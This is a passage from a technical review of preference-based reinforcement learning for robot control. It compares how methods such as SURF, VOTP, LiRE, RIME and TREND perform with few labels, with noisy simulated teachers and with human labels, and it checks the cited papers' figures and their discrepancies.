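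On the two manipulation tasks, REED's changed network, which at first processes states and actions separately, explains more of REED's gains than its use of unlabeled data does. With 2,500 labels, the network alone averaged 0.58 at pressing the button and 0.33 at sweeping. Both averages are higher than those of contrastive REED and SURF, even though the network alone learns only from the teacher's labels. On Walker-walk with 500 labels, however, the network alone scored 0.68, below PEBBLE, so REED's gain there came from learning the dynamics.

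Metcalf and colleagues also froze the finished reward models and used them to train new policies from scratch. On Walker-walk, the new policies usually did slightly worse than the ones that had learned alongside the reward model, which suggests that the reward models had overfitted to the states those first policies visited. A set of labels large enough to train one policy may therefore be too small to train a reusable reward model.

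Extra labels hardly helped PEBBLE when it learned from camera images. Its score on Walker-walk rose from 0.06 with 50 labels to 0.11 with 1,000, while contrastive REED's rose from 0.28 to 0.61. More labels don't solve the problem when the networks can't extract useful information from the images. Park and colleagues had needed only 200 labels from images, but they used a policy learner designed for images.

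### STRAPPER and the triplet loss

Kang and colleagues used label budgets similar to SURF's: 100 for Walker-walk, 1,000 for Quadruped-walk, 400 for opening a window and 2,000 for pressing a button. They ran each method three times and published the results only as curves. In the introduction, they claim that STRAPPER consistently outperforms earlier methods, but in the results section they claim only that it is better than or competitive with the others on manipulation tasks. On the walking tasks, its peer regularization lowered performance.

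The comparison with SURF has another problem. SURF draws 100 unlabeled pairs per labeled pair when there are few labels and ten when there are many, but Kang and colleagues describe the reverse. This may be a mistake in the text. If it isn't, and they applied the same rule to every method, SURF had a tenth of its usual unlabeled pairs in the window-opening task.

Verma and colleagues tested their triplet and distance losses with 1,000 labels on Quadruped-walk. Their method roughly matched SAC trained with the true reward, which reached a return of about 980, while PEBBLE reached about 400. With 10,000 labels for sweeping an object into a hole, their method succeeded almost every time. They report a success rate of about 75% for SURF on that task, but they took this figure from SURF's paper and didn't rerun the method. They don't report how many runs they averaged for their own results.

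Their PEBBLE result is much lower than Metcalf and colleagues' for the same task and budget. A return of 400 is 41% of SAC's, while Metcalf and colleagues report a score of 0.86 for PEBBLE with 1,000 labels. The first figure is a level of performance and the second is an average over training, but both could describe similar runs only if PEBBLE had been far ahead of SAC early on, so differences in code or luck are a more likely explanation. A new method can therefore appear to double PEBBLE's performance in one laboratory and barely improve on it in another.

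### Ten labels on recorded data

In these online experiments, the robot gathers new experience while it learns. In 2026, Luu and colleagues retested SURF offline, alongside VOTP and several other methods. They gave each method ten labels and ran it five times. The labels-only baseline fits a reward model to the ten labels, then trains a policy with implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm. SURF and VOTP also use IQL in these tests.

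The Meta-World figures below are success rates in percent, and the locomotion figures are D4RL scores, where 100 is roughly expert level. The number after ± is the standard deviation across runs. LiRE is a method that ranks the labeled clips, and the zero-reward column gives IQL's results when every step has a reward of zero.

| Dataset | Zero reward | Ten labels alone | SURF | LiRE | VOTP | True reward |
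|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 59.6 ± 2.1 | 36.8 ± 13.2 | 74.4 ± 10.3 | 84.0 ± 4.9 | 84.0 ± 8.4 | 79.2 ± 5.9 |
| Opening a drawer | 61.0 ± 1.7 | 36.0 ± 13.6 | 57.6 ± 15.7 | 70.0 ± 6.3 | 71.2 ± 11.7 | 83.2 ± 4.7 |
| Sliding a plate | 38.4 ± 2.0 | 15.2 ± 5.9 | 23.2 ± 5.9 | 38.0 ± 7.5 | 57.6 ± 5.4 | 56.0 ± 11.9 |
| Sweeping into a hole | 46.6 ± 2.6 | 36.0 ± 8.0 | 40.8 ± 4.7 | 64.0 ± 10.2 | 57.6 ± 7.4 | 65.6 ± 5.4 |
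| **Meta-World average** | 51.4 | 31.0 | 49.0 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 71.0 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 53.6 ± 1.4 | 89.1 ± 18.4 | 65.5 ± 17.0 | 106.3 ± 7.2 | 105.7 ± 6.0 | 104.5 ± 4.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.4 ± 2.7 | 32.4 ± 27.1 | 64.9 ± 9.4 | 71.3 ± 16.0 | 66.3 ± 5.6 | 72.6 ± 4.9 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.7 ± 7.7 | 103.4 ± 7.0 | 103.2 ± 15.1 | 109.7 ± 1.1 | 108.1 ± 2.2 | 109.9 ± 0.5 |
| **Locomotion average** | 57.9 | 75.0 | 77.9 | 95.8 | 93.4 | 95.7 |

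Luu and colleagues print SURF's Meta-World average as 51.0, but their four results for it average 49.0.

SURF raised the Meta-World average by 18 points compared with using the ten labels alone. In locomotion, it doubled the score on Walker2d's medium-replay data but lowered the score on Hopper by 24 points. Luu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate pseudo-labels hurt SURF on Hopper through confirmation bias. This is plausible because a network can fit ten labels in many ways and still make confident predictions about other pairs. SURF's settings may also have contributed. Luu and colleagues tried confidence thresholds of 0.99 and 0.999 but list no search over the loss weight λ, which mattered more than the threshold in Park and colleagues' tests.

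VOTP came close to the limit for this kind of method. Luu and colleagues also trained the baseline with the scripted teacher's labels on all the unlabeled pairs. This version averaged 92.8 on the three locomotion datasets, slightly below VOTP. Its four Meta-World results average 73.1, although the paper lists the average as 80.1. Perfect pseudo-labels would have added about five points to VOTP's Meta-World average and nothing to its locomotion average.

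### When a constant reward beats ten labels

Luu and colleagues included the zero reward to check that results on their datasets depend on the quality of the reward. It also shows how little ten labels alone achieve on Meta-World, where the labels-only baseline did worse than the zero reward on all four tasks. The baseline's average of 31.0 was also below the 34.2 that IQL reached with the true reward's sign reversed. SURF did worse than the zero reward on three of the four tasks. Its deficit was small compared with the spread on the drawer task, but on the plate task it was 15 points, more than five times the standard error.

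The explanation lies in how IQL trains a policy. IQL imitates the recorded actions and gives each one the weight

exp(β · A),

where A, the advantage, estimates how much better the action is than the usual behaviour in that state. The setting β controls how strongly IQL favours actions with a high advantage. If every reward is zero, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so the policy copies all the recorded behaviour equally. Plain imitation of the Meta-World data did in fact score 51.9 on average, almost the same as the zero reward.

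An inaccurate reward harms the policy by making it copy the wrong actions more often. Luu and colleagues set β to 10 on Meta-World, so if the reward model's errors inflate an action's advantage by 0.3, the action's weight grows by a factor of e³, or about 20. They set β to 3 for locomotion, where the same error multiplies the weight by only 2.5. This may partly explain why ten labels alone beat the zero reward on all three locomotion datasets but on none of the Meta-World tasks, although the scale of the learned rewards also differs between the two.

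The labels-only baseline is therefore easy to beat on Meta-World. It had the lowest average of the nine preference-based methods in the benchmark, including three that don't learn an explicit reward. A method can double the baseline's score and still only match what imitation would have achieved without any labels. Beating the zero reward is a stricter test, and VOTP did so by 10 to 24 points on all four tasks.

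The zero reward also shows which locomotion results are informative. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, it scored 100.7 and the true reward scored 109.9, leaving only nine points to distinguish good methods from useless ones. Shin and colleagues had found a similar problem on Hopper's medium data. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, the gap between the zero reward and the true reward is 53 points, and SURF, LiRE and VOTP all closed most of it.

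### Ranking clips instead of adding unlabeled ones

Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE), which Choi and colleagues published in 2024, orders the labeled clips from worst to best and trains the reward model on the comparisons this order implies, without using unlabeled data. If the teacher prefers A to B and B to C, LiRE infers that A should also beat C without requesting a label for that pair.

For the same number of questions, ranking gives the reward model more comparisons among fewer clips. A ranked list of n clips contains n(n − 1)/2 labeled pairs, so six clips give 15. Ten well-chosen questions are always enough to rank six clips. Ten questions about unrelated pairs would give only ten labeled pairs, but they could cover 20 different clips. A ranking also shows how far apart two clips are in rank, while an ordinary label shows only which one is better.

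With ten labels, LiRE averaged 64.0 on Meta-World and VOTP averaged 67.6. In locomotion, LiRE was slightly ahead, at 95.8 to VOTP's 93.4. VOTP's lead on Meta-World comes entirely from the plate task. Without that task, LiRE averages 72.7 and VOTP 70.9. LiRE therefore achieves most of VOTP's gain over ten labels alone without using unlabeled clips, video rendering or a video network.

This weakens the usual argument for pseudo-labels, which rests on comparing them with a baseline that uses each label only once and only for the pair the teacher saw. SURF, which had the same ten labels and thousands of unlabeled pairs, was 15 points behind LiRE on Meta-World and 18 behind in locomotion. Unlabeled clips may still be useful, though. The gap on the plate task is almost 20 points, nearly five times its standard error, and LiRE did no better there than the zero reward. The two ideas could also work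 together, as Luu and colleagues point out, since a ranked list could supply the labeled pairs for VOTP.

Some of the similarity between LiRE and VOTP may simply come from the linear score function that VOTP's reward model uses on Meta-World, which Luu and colleagues took from Choi and colleagues' paper. The Bradley-Terry formula compares exp R(A) with exp R(B), whereas a linear score compares R(A) with R(B) directly. If clips A and B have reward sums of 3 and 1, the probability of preferring A is 0.88 with the exponential version and 0.75 with the linear one. To reach 0.99 with the linear score, A's sum must be 99 times B's, so the model has to separate good clips from bad ones much more strongly. SURF was designed with the exponential version, but Luu and colleagues don't report VOTP's Meta-World results with it, so the effect of the formula is unknown.

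The ranking of methods depends heavily on the task. APPO, which treats preference learning as a game between a policy and a model of the robot's dynamics, averaged 51.6 on Meta-World, slightly above SURF, but 28.2 on the three locomotion datasets, about half the score of the zero reward. Flow-to-Better, which trains a generative model to turn clips into better ones, averaged 48.6 on Meta-World and 83.7 on locomotion. It took about two days per run, compared with less than two hours for VOTP.

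### Where labels alone catch up

Luu and colleagues also varied the number of labels from 5 to 1,000. In the D4RL locomotion tasks, the labels-only baseline needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match a policy trained on the true reward. On Meta-World it needed about 1,000. VOTP reached that level with fewer labels than either the baseline or SURF on every dataset they tested except Walker2d's medium-replay data.

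At four seconds per answer, ten labels take 40 seconds and 100 take under seven minutes, so VOTP saves a person about six minutes at most in D4RL locomotion. On Meta-World, 1,000 labels take 67 minutes, so it saves about an hour per task. But the user has to render the clips as video and extract their features, and extraction took about 20 minutes for 50,000 clips on one graphics card. That is worthwhile if computing time is cheap, but for locomotion, answering 90 more questions would be simpler.

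Earlier studies often used far more labels than the baseline needed here. According to Luu and colleagues, most work on D4RL used up to 500 labels, and work on Meta-World typically used up to 10,000. A comparison at 500 labels on D4RL would show almost no benefit from unlabeled clips, because labels alone already reach the level of the true reward, while a comparison at ten labels shows a large benefit. The benefit a paper reports therefore depends on its label budget.

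### Why there is no single minimum

Sweeping an object into a hole appears in both the online and the offline experiments. Verma and colleagues used 10,000 labels online and succeeded almost every time, while VOTP used ten labels offline and succeeded 57.6% of the time, close to the 65.6% reached with the true reward. These label counts are not directly comparable. The recorded offline data already contain enough successful attempts for plain imitation to succeed 49% of the time, and even the true reward adds little to that. An online policy starts with no skill and ends much higher, and its reward model has to score everything the robot tries during training.

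The minimum number of labels also depends on how success is measured. Park and colleagues looked for the label budget at which the learning curve reaches that of SAC. Metcalf and colleagues averaged performance over the whole run, which penalizes slow learning. Luu and colleagues used the score at the end of training. A method that learns slowly but finishes well would therefore have a lower minimum under the final score than under the average.

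With very few labels, the result also depends on which clips the teacher sees. On Walker2d's medium-replay data, training on ten labels alone averaged 32.4 with a standard deviation of 27.1, so some runs must have done fairly well while others learned almost nothing. VOTP's standard deviation on the same data was only 5.6. Luu and colleagues don't state whether each run drew its own ten pairs. If all five runs used the same ten, the spread reflects only the randomness in training, not the choice of pairs. Someone teaching a robot labels only one set of pairs, so the number of labels that works nine times out of ten matters more to them than the number that works on average.

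Whether ten labels are enough depends heavily on the setting. Leaving out ties, ten questions can be answered in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, so for a given set of questions and a given random seed, training can produce at most 1,024 different reward models. Ten labels are enough only if one of these models is good, and the data, the network and the policy learner must supply all other information about the task. In VOTP, much of that information comes from the pretrained video network. In locomotion, the clips probably differ mainly in how fast and how steadily the robot moves, so a few answers can show which kind of movement is better. A task with several competing goals, such as carrying a full cup quickly without spilling, would need more labels.

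### What error-free answers hide

The scripted teacher always picks the better of two clips, even if their total rewards differ by a thousandth, which makes close comparisons unusually valuable. PEBBLE, SURF and REED query pairs on which their reward networks disagree, and many of these are likely to be close. A ranking method also has to compare neighbours in its list, which are the most similar clips it has. In simulation these pairs are no harder to label than easy ones, but a person might call them ties or guess.

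Experiments with error-free answers also can't show how far one mistake can spread. If a program is inserting a sixth clip into a ranked list of five, and the new clip is better than all of them, it first compares the new clip with the middle one. If the teacher wrongly prefers the middle clip, the program then searches only the lower half, and the best clip ends up fourth. That one wrong answer makes three of the 15 pairs wrong, whereas in a set of ten unrelated pairs it would make only one wrong.

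Information theory gives a rough idea of the cost. A perfect answer to an even question carries one bit. If the teacher errs at random in 10% of answers, each answer carries only

1 + 0.1 · log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 = 0.53 bits.

It would then take at least 19 answers to convey as much information as ten perfect ones, and more in practice, because no learning method uses all of it.

The label counts also exclude what researchers learn from the simulator while choosing settings. Luu and colleagues tuned VOTP's preference threshold, and tried two confidence thresholds for SURF and four list settings for LiRE. Picking the setting with the highest success rate uses information about the true reward that no teacher supplied. This hardly matters with 10,000 labels, but with ten, choosing the best of four settings can add as much as two bits of information to the ten bits in the labels. Someone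 with a real robot would have to run more trials to get those two bits.

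## Experiments in which the simulated teacher makes mistakes

B-Pref, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, includes a scripted teacher with adjustable faults. Because the true reward is known, experimenters can measure how much each fault lowers the agent's performance.

### Five faults and their formulas

Let r(A, t) be the true reward at step t of clip A, T(A) the total over the clip, and H the number of steps. The teacher gives the clip a value,

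V(A) = sum over t of γ^(H − t) · r(A, t),

and prefers A to B with probability

exp(β · V(A)) / (exp(β · V(A)) + exp(β · V(B))).

If γ is below 1, the simulated teacher gives less weight to early steps. A larger β makes it choose the better clip more reliably. The error-free teacher has γ = 1 and an infinite β.

| Fault | Rule | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | Pick A with the probability above | β = 1 |
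| Short-sightedness | Prefer the clip with the larger V | γ = 0.9 |
| Random flips | Reverse the correct answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skipped pairs | Give no answer if T(A) and T(B) are both below δ | δ adapts |
| Ties | Answer "equal" if −δ < T(A) − T(B) < δ | δ adapts |

The threshold δ is a tenth of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of that length, so the teacher becomes more demanding as the robot improves. Lee and colleagues give the teacher one fault at a time.

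With noisy choice, the teacher makes mistakes mostly on pairs of clips with similar total rewards. At β = 1, it picks the worse clip 27% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 0.7% of the time when they differ by 5. The error rate at a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. If every reward were ten times larger, a gap of 1 would become 10 and the errors would almost disappear. Random flips are equally likely at any gap, so the teacher is as likely to prefer a fall to a good walk as to misjudge two similar walks.

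A short-sighted teacher causes a problem for cropping because it gives later steps more weight. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight. SURF's crops can remove all ten but keep the label, which depended mostly on them.

Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE often did badly with noisy choice and random flips, the two faults that produce plainly wrong labels. Skips and ties were harmless, and on Quadruped they gave better results than perfect labels. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports results for PEBBLE with most of these teachers. The locomotion numbers are returns, with a maximum of about 1,000, and the other two columns are success rates in percent.

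| Teacher | Walker-walk | Quadruped-walk | Pressing a button | Hammering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 877 | 620 | 100 | 37 |
| Ties | 931 | 743 | 100 | 53 |
| Skipped pairs | 904 | 776 | 100 | 55 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 623 | 99.8 | 48 |
| 30% flipped | 431 | 125 | 22 | 9 |

The last row comes from a separate experiment. The differences among the first four rows are mostly within the spread between runs, but the drop in the last row is far larger. A tie label may help because it keeps the two reward sums close together, while a perfect label on a nearly equal pair pushes them apart over a difference that hardly matters.

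### Why one error costs more when labels are few

If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label among ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. At a 20% error rate, it is 89%. The share of wrong labels also varies more between small sets than between large ones. At a 20% error rate, about one in nine sets of ten labels has no errors, and about one in eight has four or more. In sets of 1,000 labels, the share would nearly always be between 17% and 23%.

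With more labels, correct answers are also more likely to outnumber wrong ones. Suppose a task involves 20 kinds of comparison, such as a fall versus a walk. A thousand labels give 50 of each kind, and at a 20% error rate the chance that at least half of those 50 are wrong is about two in a million. Ten labels cover at most half of the kinds, and a kind that appears once has a 20% chance of being wrong, with no other label to correct it.

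Pseudo-labels can multiply a teacher's mistake. Suppose there are ten labels and 10,000 unlabeled pairs of clips, and in one label the teacher has mistakenly preferred a robot lying on its back to one that stands. A large reward network can fit all ten labels, so it learns to reward lying down. If 15% of the stored clips show that posture, 25.5% of random pairs contain exactly one of them. If the network confidently predicts that the lying robot is preferred in all of those pairs, one wrong label becomes 2,550 wrong pseudo-labels. The other nine labels prevent this only if some of them rank lying down as worse.

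VOTP's video matching limits the damage from a single wrong label. With ten labeled pairs, each pair can contribute at most 0.1 to a score, which is too little to reach the thresholds used on D4RL. One wrong label therefore can't create a pseudo-label by itself, although it can push a score across the threshold if the score is already close. Two wrong labels that favour the same kind of clip can create one, and at a 20% error rate the chance of two or more errors among ten labels is 62%.

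The policy learner can amplify the error again. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is off by δ per step on average, the estimate of total future reward can be off by up to δ/(1 − d), where d is the discount factor. They use a discount factor of 0.99, so the error can grow a hundredfold in the worst case, when the errors all have the same sign.

### SURF with flipped labels

Cheng and colleagues ran SURF, PEBBLE and their own method, RIME, at five error rates of up to 30%, with ten runs at each. The table shows averages over the five rates.

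| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah-run | 605 | 341 | 602 |
| Quadruped-walk | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Pressing a button (%) | 50.1 | 42.6 | 85.7 |
| Sweeping into a hole (%) | 19.1 | 16.0 | 52.0 |
| Hammering (%) | 26.2 | 11.4 | 42.3 |

SURF scored below PEBBLE on all six tasks. The gap could be due to chance on the button and sweeping tasks, but on Walker-walk SURF earned less than a third of PEBBLE's return. Cheng and colleagues conclude that methods designed to use fewer labels rely too heavily on label quality.

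The table doesn't show how much of SURF's deficit comes from the errors, because their comparison with an error-free teacher leaves SURF out. In Metcalf and colleagues' reruns with 500 correct labels, SURF was already far behind PEBBLE on Cheetah-run, so its low score there may have little to do with flipped labels. SURF was slightly ahead on Walker-walk in the reruns, so its collapse to 211 with flipped labels is better evidence that pseudo-labels spread errors.

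Cheng and colleagues also used large label budgets, with at least 500 labels on Walker-walk and 10,000 on the button task, and doubled those numbers at error rates of 20% and above. SURF's advantage with correct labels was greatest at 50 to 100 labels. These experiments don't show whether that advantage would hold with flipped labels at such a small budget, and the small-sample arithmetic suggests that results would vary a lot between runs.

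### Filtering and reversing suspect labels

RIME looks for labels to which the reward model assigns a very low probability. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize exceptions, so these labels are more likely to be wrong.

Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the wrong one. The loss on a wrong label must therefore be at least

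−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)).

If ρ is 0.1, the model gives every correct answer at least 0.905, and a wrong label has a loss of at least 2.35. RIME accepts a label if its loss is below

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + b · s.

The first two terms approximate the bound, with ρ set to the largest loss among the labels used in the last update. The spread of the losses is s. Because b falls from 3 to 1 during training, the filter is lenient at first, when new kinds of behaviour can make correct labels look surprising.

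RIME reverses a label if its loss exceeds 6.91, which means that the model gives the teacher's answer a probability below 0.001. A reversed label is a pseudo-label with a confidence threshold of 0.999, SURF's strictest setting, except that it overrides an answer the teacher gave. RIME discards labels whose loss is too high to accept but too low to reverse.

A filter like this needs a reasonable reward model from the start, or it will discard correct labels and keep wrong ones. RIME therefore trains the reward model during the exploration phase to predict the exploration reward, and keeps both that model and the Q-function when the labels arrive, whereas PEBBLE keeps only the policy.

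Cheng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time, with 30% of labels flipped and five runs per version.

| Version | Walker-walk | Pressing a button (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 22.0 |
| Early training only | 483 | 25.8 |
| Filter and reversal, no early training | 457 | 64.7 |
| Early training and reversal, no filter | 492 | 35.1 |
| Early training and filter, no reversal | 693 | 51.4 |
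| Full RIME | 741 | 80.0 |

Filtering matters on both tasks. Walker-walk, which has far fewer labels, also needs the early training. The benefit of reversing labels is less certain, since the difference between 693 and 741 is much smaller than the spread between runs.

A simpler filter also worked fairly well. It drops up to 30% of the labels, choosing those with the largest losses, and scored 572 on Walker-walk and 74.1% on the button task. That limit equals the true error rate, which a person teaching a robot wouldn't know. Label smoothing, which still favours the wrong clip when a label is wrong, didn't help. It scored 425 on Walker-walk and 27.8% on the button task. Lee and colleagues had also found only marginal gains from smoothing at a 10% error rate.

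RIME still needs more labels as the errors increase. With 500 labels on Walker-walk, it scored 909 at a 10% error rate, 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. Doubling the labels at 30% raised the score to 741. Information theory predicts that even more labels would be needed. An answer with a 30% chance of being wrong carries 0.12 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits at 10%, so matching the information in 500 labels at 10% would take over 2,200 at 30%.

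### Networks that check one another's labels

A network that filters its own training data can keep the labels that agree with its mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) uses three reward networks to reduce this risk. Each network picks the 60% of labels in a batch on which its loss is smallest. The first network's selection trains the second, the second's trains the third, and the third's trains the first. The networks start with different weights and train on the data in different orders, which keeps them from becoming too similar.

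If 40% of the labels are wrong, keeping 60% of them would at best retain every correct label and no wrong ones. If 20% are wrong, keeping 60% discards at least a quarter of the correct labels. The best proportion to keep therefore depends on the error rate, which the user would have to guess.

TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations. The robot first learns to imitate them, which replaces PEBBLE's exploration phase. The demonstrations then make up half of each batch of policy training data, falling to a quarter over the first 50,000 steps, so part of the training signal is always free of label errors.

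Huang and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels in three Meta-World tasks and ran each method five times. With 40% of labels flipped, TREND's success rate beat the baselines by nearly 40 percentage points on button pressing, 60 on drawer opening and 70 on hammering. The baselines had the same number of demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone can't explain the lead. In a separate test on the button task, the three-network selection greatly improved performance by itself, and adding one demonstration improved it further.

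At a 40% error rate, a label carries only 0.03 bits of information, so it makes sense to get information from another source. But preferences were supposed to remove the need for demonstrations, and few people could give demonstrations for a four-legged robot.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) cites RIME alongside *Mixing corrupted preferences* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2024), or MCP. MCP is named after a different remedy, blending examples and their labels, which Arazo and colleagues used against confirmation bias. If a program blends a pair wrongly labeled A, with weight 0.6, and a pair correctly labeled B, with weight 0.4, the blended pair has a target of 0.6 for A, so the program is no longer trained to be nearly certain of the wrong answer. Mixing doesn't require deciding which labels are suspect, but it weakens the correct ones too.

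### STRAPPER's noise test

Kang and colleagues tested STRAPPER on Walker-walk with increasingly unreliable labels, using the simulated teacher mistakes from B-Pref. PEBBLE's performance fell as the labels got noisier, and three semi-supervised alternatives, including pseudo-labels alone, were also unstable. STRAPPER was more stable and outperformed all four. In a second test, the researchers reduced the number of labels as well as their quality. Having fewer labels hurt PEBBLE's performance more than having worse ones, and STRAPPER reduced the drop in performance.

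These results come from one task and appear only as plots, but they show that unlabeled pairs aren't always harmful when the teacher errs. Random label flips suit STRAPPER because they meet peer regularization's assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong.

### Errors on similar clips

People make most of their mistakes on clips that are hard to tell apart. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, built a scripted teacher that errs only there. It compares the total rewards of the two full recordings from which the clips come. If

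−ε · R < (total of recording A) − (total of recording B) < ε · R,

where R is the average total of the last ten recordings, the teacher picks a clip at random.

Although ε is called the error rate, it is the width of the band in which the teacher guesses. At ε = 0.3, between 64% and 76% of the questions chosen by disagreement were in that band, depending on the task. Half of those random answers should be wrong, so the actual error rate was 32% to 38%. Two clips can also earn the same total reward even though one shows a fall and the other a good run, and the teacher then guesses on a pair that any person could judge.

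Choosing questions by disagreement makes the problem worse. Suppose several networks estimate the gap in reward between two clips with errors of up to 1 in either direction. Their probabilities range from 0.27 to 0.73 if the true gap is 0, but only from 0.982 to 0.998 if it is 5. The same uncertainty about reward therefore produces much more disagreement on a close pair. Mu and colleagues prove an approximate version of this result.

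S-EPOA first trains the robot, without labels, to perform a range of distinct behaviours called skills. It then picks questions by multiplying two factors, one for the difference in estimated reward between the two skills being compared and one for the disagreement between the networks. This reduced the share of questions in the guessing band from 76% to 54% on Walker-run, but only from 75% to 71% on Quadruped-run. S-EPOA learned better than PEBBLE, SURF and RIME in most of the locomotion tests. On Quadruped-run it also learned faster with a perfect teacher, so not all of its lead comes from avoiding errors.

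S-EPOA's lead over SURF is smaller than it looks in the learning curves. With ε = 0.3 and 500 labels, S-EPOA scored 444 and SURF scored 404, with a standard deviation of 116 for SURF. With 2,000 labels, the scores were 507 and 488. S-EPOA includes SURF's pseudo-labels and cropping, and removing them worsened results for S-EPOA and for baselines built on PEBBLE. Pseudo-labels and cropping together therefore helped when errors were confined to close recordings, but SURF did badly when errors could affect any pair.

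In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead let the teacher decline to answer. In their offline experiments, the teacher skips a pair if the clips' total rewards differ by less than ε times the average total for a clip of that length. B-Pref's teacher can also skip pairs, but only when both clips are poor. CLARIFY trains a network to represent each clip as a point in an abstract space, moving two clips closer together if the teacher skipped the pair and further apart if it could judge them. It then favours asking about pairs separated by distances at which the teacher has often given clear answers.

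With ε = 0.5, the teacher could judge 76% of CLARIFY's questions about turning a dial, compared with 32% of those chosen by disagreement. CLARIFY had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons across nine tasks and two values of ε. The size of its lead is uncertain because a plain reward model succeeded at turning the dial 14% of the time in the main results, but 50% of the time with only 100 labels in the paper's test of different label budgets. CLARIFY reached 60% with 100 labels.

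The clearest questions aren't always the most useful. Disagreement sampling produced the fewest clear questions on all four tasks where Mu and colleagues counted them, yet the method that used it beat the plain reward model on most tasks. When they asked only about the pairs most likely to be clear, success at turning the dial fell from 78% to 61%, probably because the questions became too similar. In B-Pref, uncertainty-based selection also led to more ties on Quadruped but produced better policies. Asking about close pairs seems worthwhile if the teacher can call a tie or decline to answer, but harmful if the teacher has to guess.

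### Do confident pseudo-labels avoid close pairs?

The confidence threshold removes most close pairs. If the model is roughly correct, the pairs it pseudo-labels are therefore mostly ones a person would also find easy, which may explain why pseudo-labels helped in S-EPOA. But the threshold applies to the predicted gap, and a wrong or random human label can make the model predict a large gap for a pair that barely differs in quality.

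Suppose two robots walk equally well, one with a slightly bent knee, and the teacher guesses that the bent knee is better. If the model reaches 99% confidence in that answer by rewarding the bent knee, every other pair of equal walks that differs in the same way passes a threshold of 0.99 and gets a pseudo-label favoring the bent knee. A second teacher label on a similar pair might favor the straight knee and cancel the first, but with only ten labels there may not be another such pair.

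A bias shared by many labels is worse than isolated errors. For example, if the camera hides the gap between a gripper and a cup, the teacher might label most such clips as if the robot were holding the cup. These labels are consistent, so the model fits them easily, and the resulting pseudo-labels pass SURF's threshold. RIME accepts the biased labels because their loss is small, and may discard or reverse the few correct ones. TREND's networks all learn from the same labels, so they may select the same wrong ones. These filters detect labels that don't fit the rest, which works only if errors are in the minority among similar pairs.

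*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) allows errors to depend on the pair being compared by adding an offset to the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. With a true gap of 2 and an offset of −5, the probability of a correct answer is only 0.05. An offset can represent the effect of a misleading camera angle, but the offsets need some limit, because any reward function could fit any set of labels if every pair had its own unrestricted offset.

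### What random flips leave out

Random label flips are equally likely in every session, but a real teacher's standards may change over time. Someone training a walking robot may at first prefer any clip in which it stays upright, and later prefer a fast, unsteady gait to a slow, stable one. The early labels stay in the dataset and contradict the later ones. If the early labels outnumber the later ones, a filter will flag the later ones as errors, even though they reflect the teacher's current standards.

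Flips are also independent of one another, so collecting more labels reduces their effect. But if everyone watches the same misleading camera view, they make the same mistake, and additional labels repeat it. Adding a second camera would help more than collecting more labels.

People can disagree without any of them making a mistake. If 60% of users want a robot to hand over a cup quickly and 40% want it to move slowly, the pooled labels appear to have a 40% error rate. TREND keeps the 60% of labels with the smallest loss, so it could remove exactly the minority's answers. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) lists two other approaches: learning a separate preference model for each user, or optimizing for the group that the policy serves worst. Both require knowing who gave each label, which the datasets in these experiments don't record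 because a single program gave them all.

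## Experiments with human labels and physical robots

Human mistakes follow no formula, so experiments with simulated mistakes can only suggest how well a method will work with a human teacher. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on preference learning from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half included tests with anyone other than the authors. The papers on SURF, QPA, RIME and Verma and colleagues' triplet loss are among those that did not. Of the studies that recruited outside participants, only 41% included non-experts.

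### Ten human labels on Hopper

One dataset in Luu and colleagues' main benchmark, the medium-replay recordings of the one-legged robot Hopper, has human labels. The labels come from Kim and colleagues' 2023 work on the Preference Transformer, a transformer-based reward model. Each method used ten of these labels and ran five times.

| Reward used to train the policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Scripted labels on all the unlabeled pairs | 91.3 ± 3.2 |
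| VOTP | 91.1 ± 4.7 |
| Flow-to-Better | 90.5 ± 3.9 |
| True reward | 87.5 ± 7.4 |
| LiRE | 52.1 ± 26.9 |
| A random number from 0 to 1 at every step | 48.2 ± 6.7 |
| Ten labels alone | 36.5 ± 15.4 |
| Zero at every step | 28.0 ± 8.3 |
| SURF | 9.3 ± 0.6 |
| True reward with its sign reversed | 0.6 ± 0.0 |

VOTP matched the true reward, while SURF did much worse than a reward of zero. Given the spread between runs, ten labels alone were no better than zero. Pseudo-labels therefore improved the results here with VOTP and worsened them with SURF. SURF's five runs ended very close together. Unrelated errors would normally scatter the results, so either SURF's reward models made the same mistake every time, or different mistakes all made the robot fall almost immediately.

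Besides wrong rankings, the sign of the rewards may be part of the explanation, because a Hopper run ends when the robot falls. Staying up longer raises the total reward if every step's reward is positive, but lowers it if every step's reward is negative, which encourages the robot to fall early. This is probably why random positive rewards scored higher than zero rewards. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so a model can rank every clip correctly and still train the robot to fall, unless the program shifts the rewards afterwards.

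The result is suggestive, but it comes from one dataset and doesn't cleanly compare human with scripted labels. Luu and colleagues used human labels there because scripted ones had been ineffective for the baselines even in large quantities, so there is no score for ten scripted labels to compare with the human-label scores.
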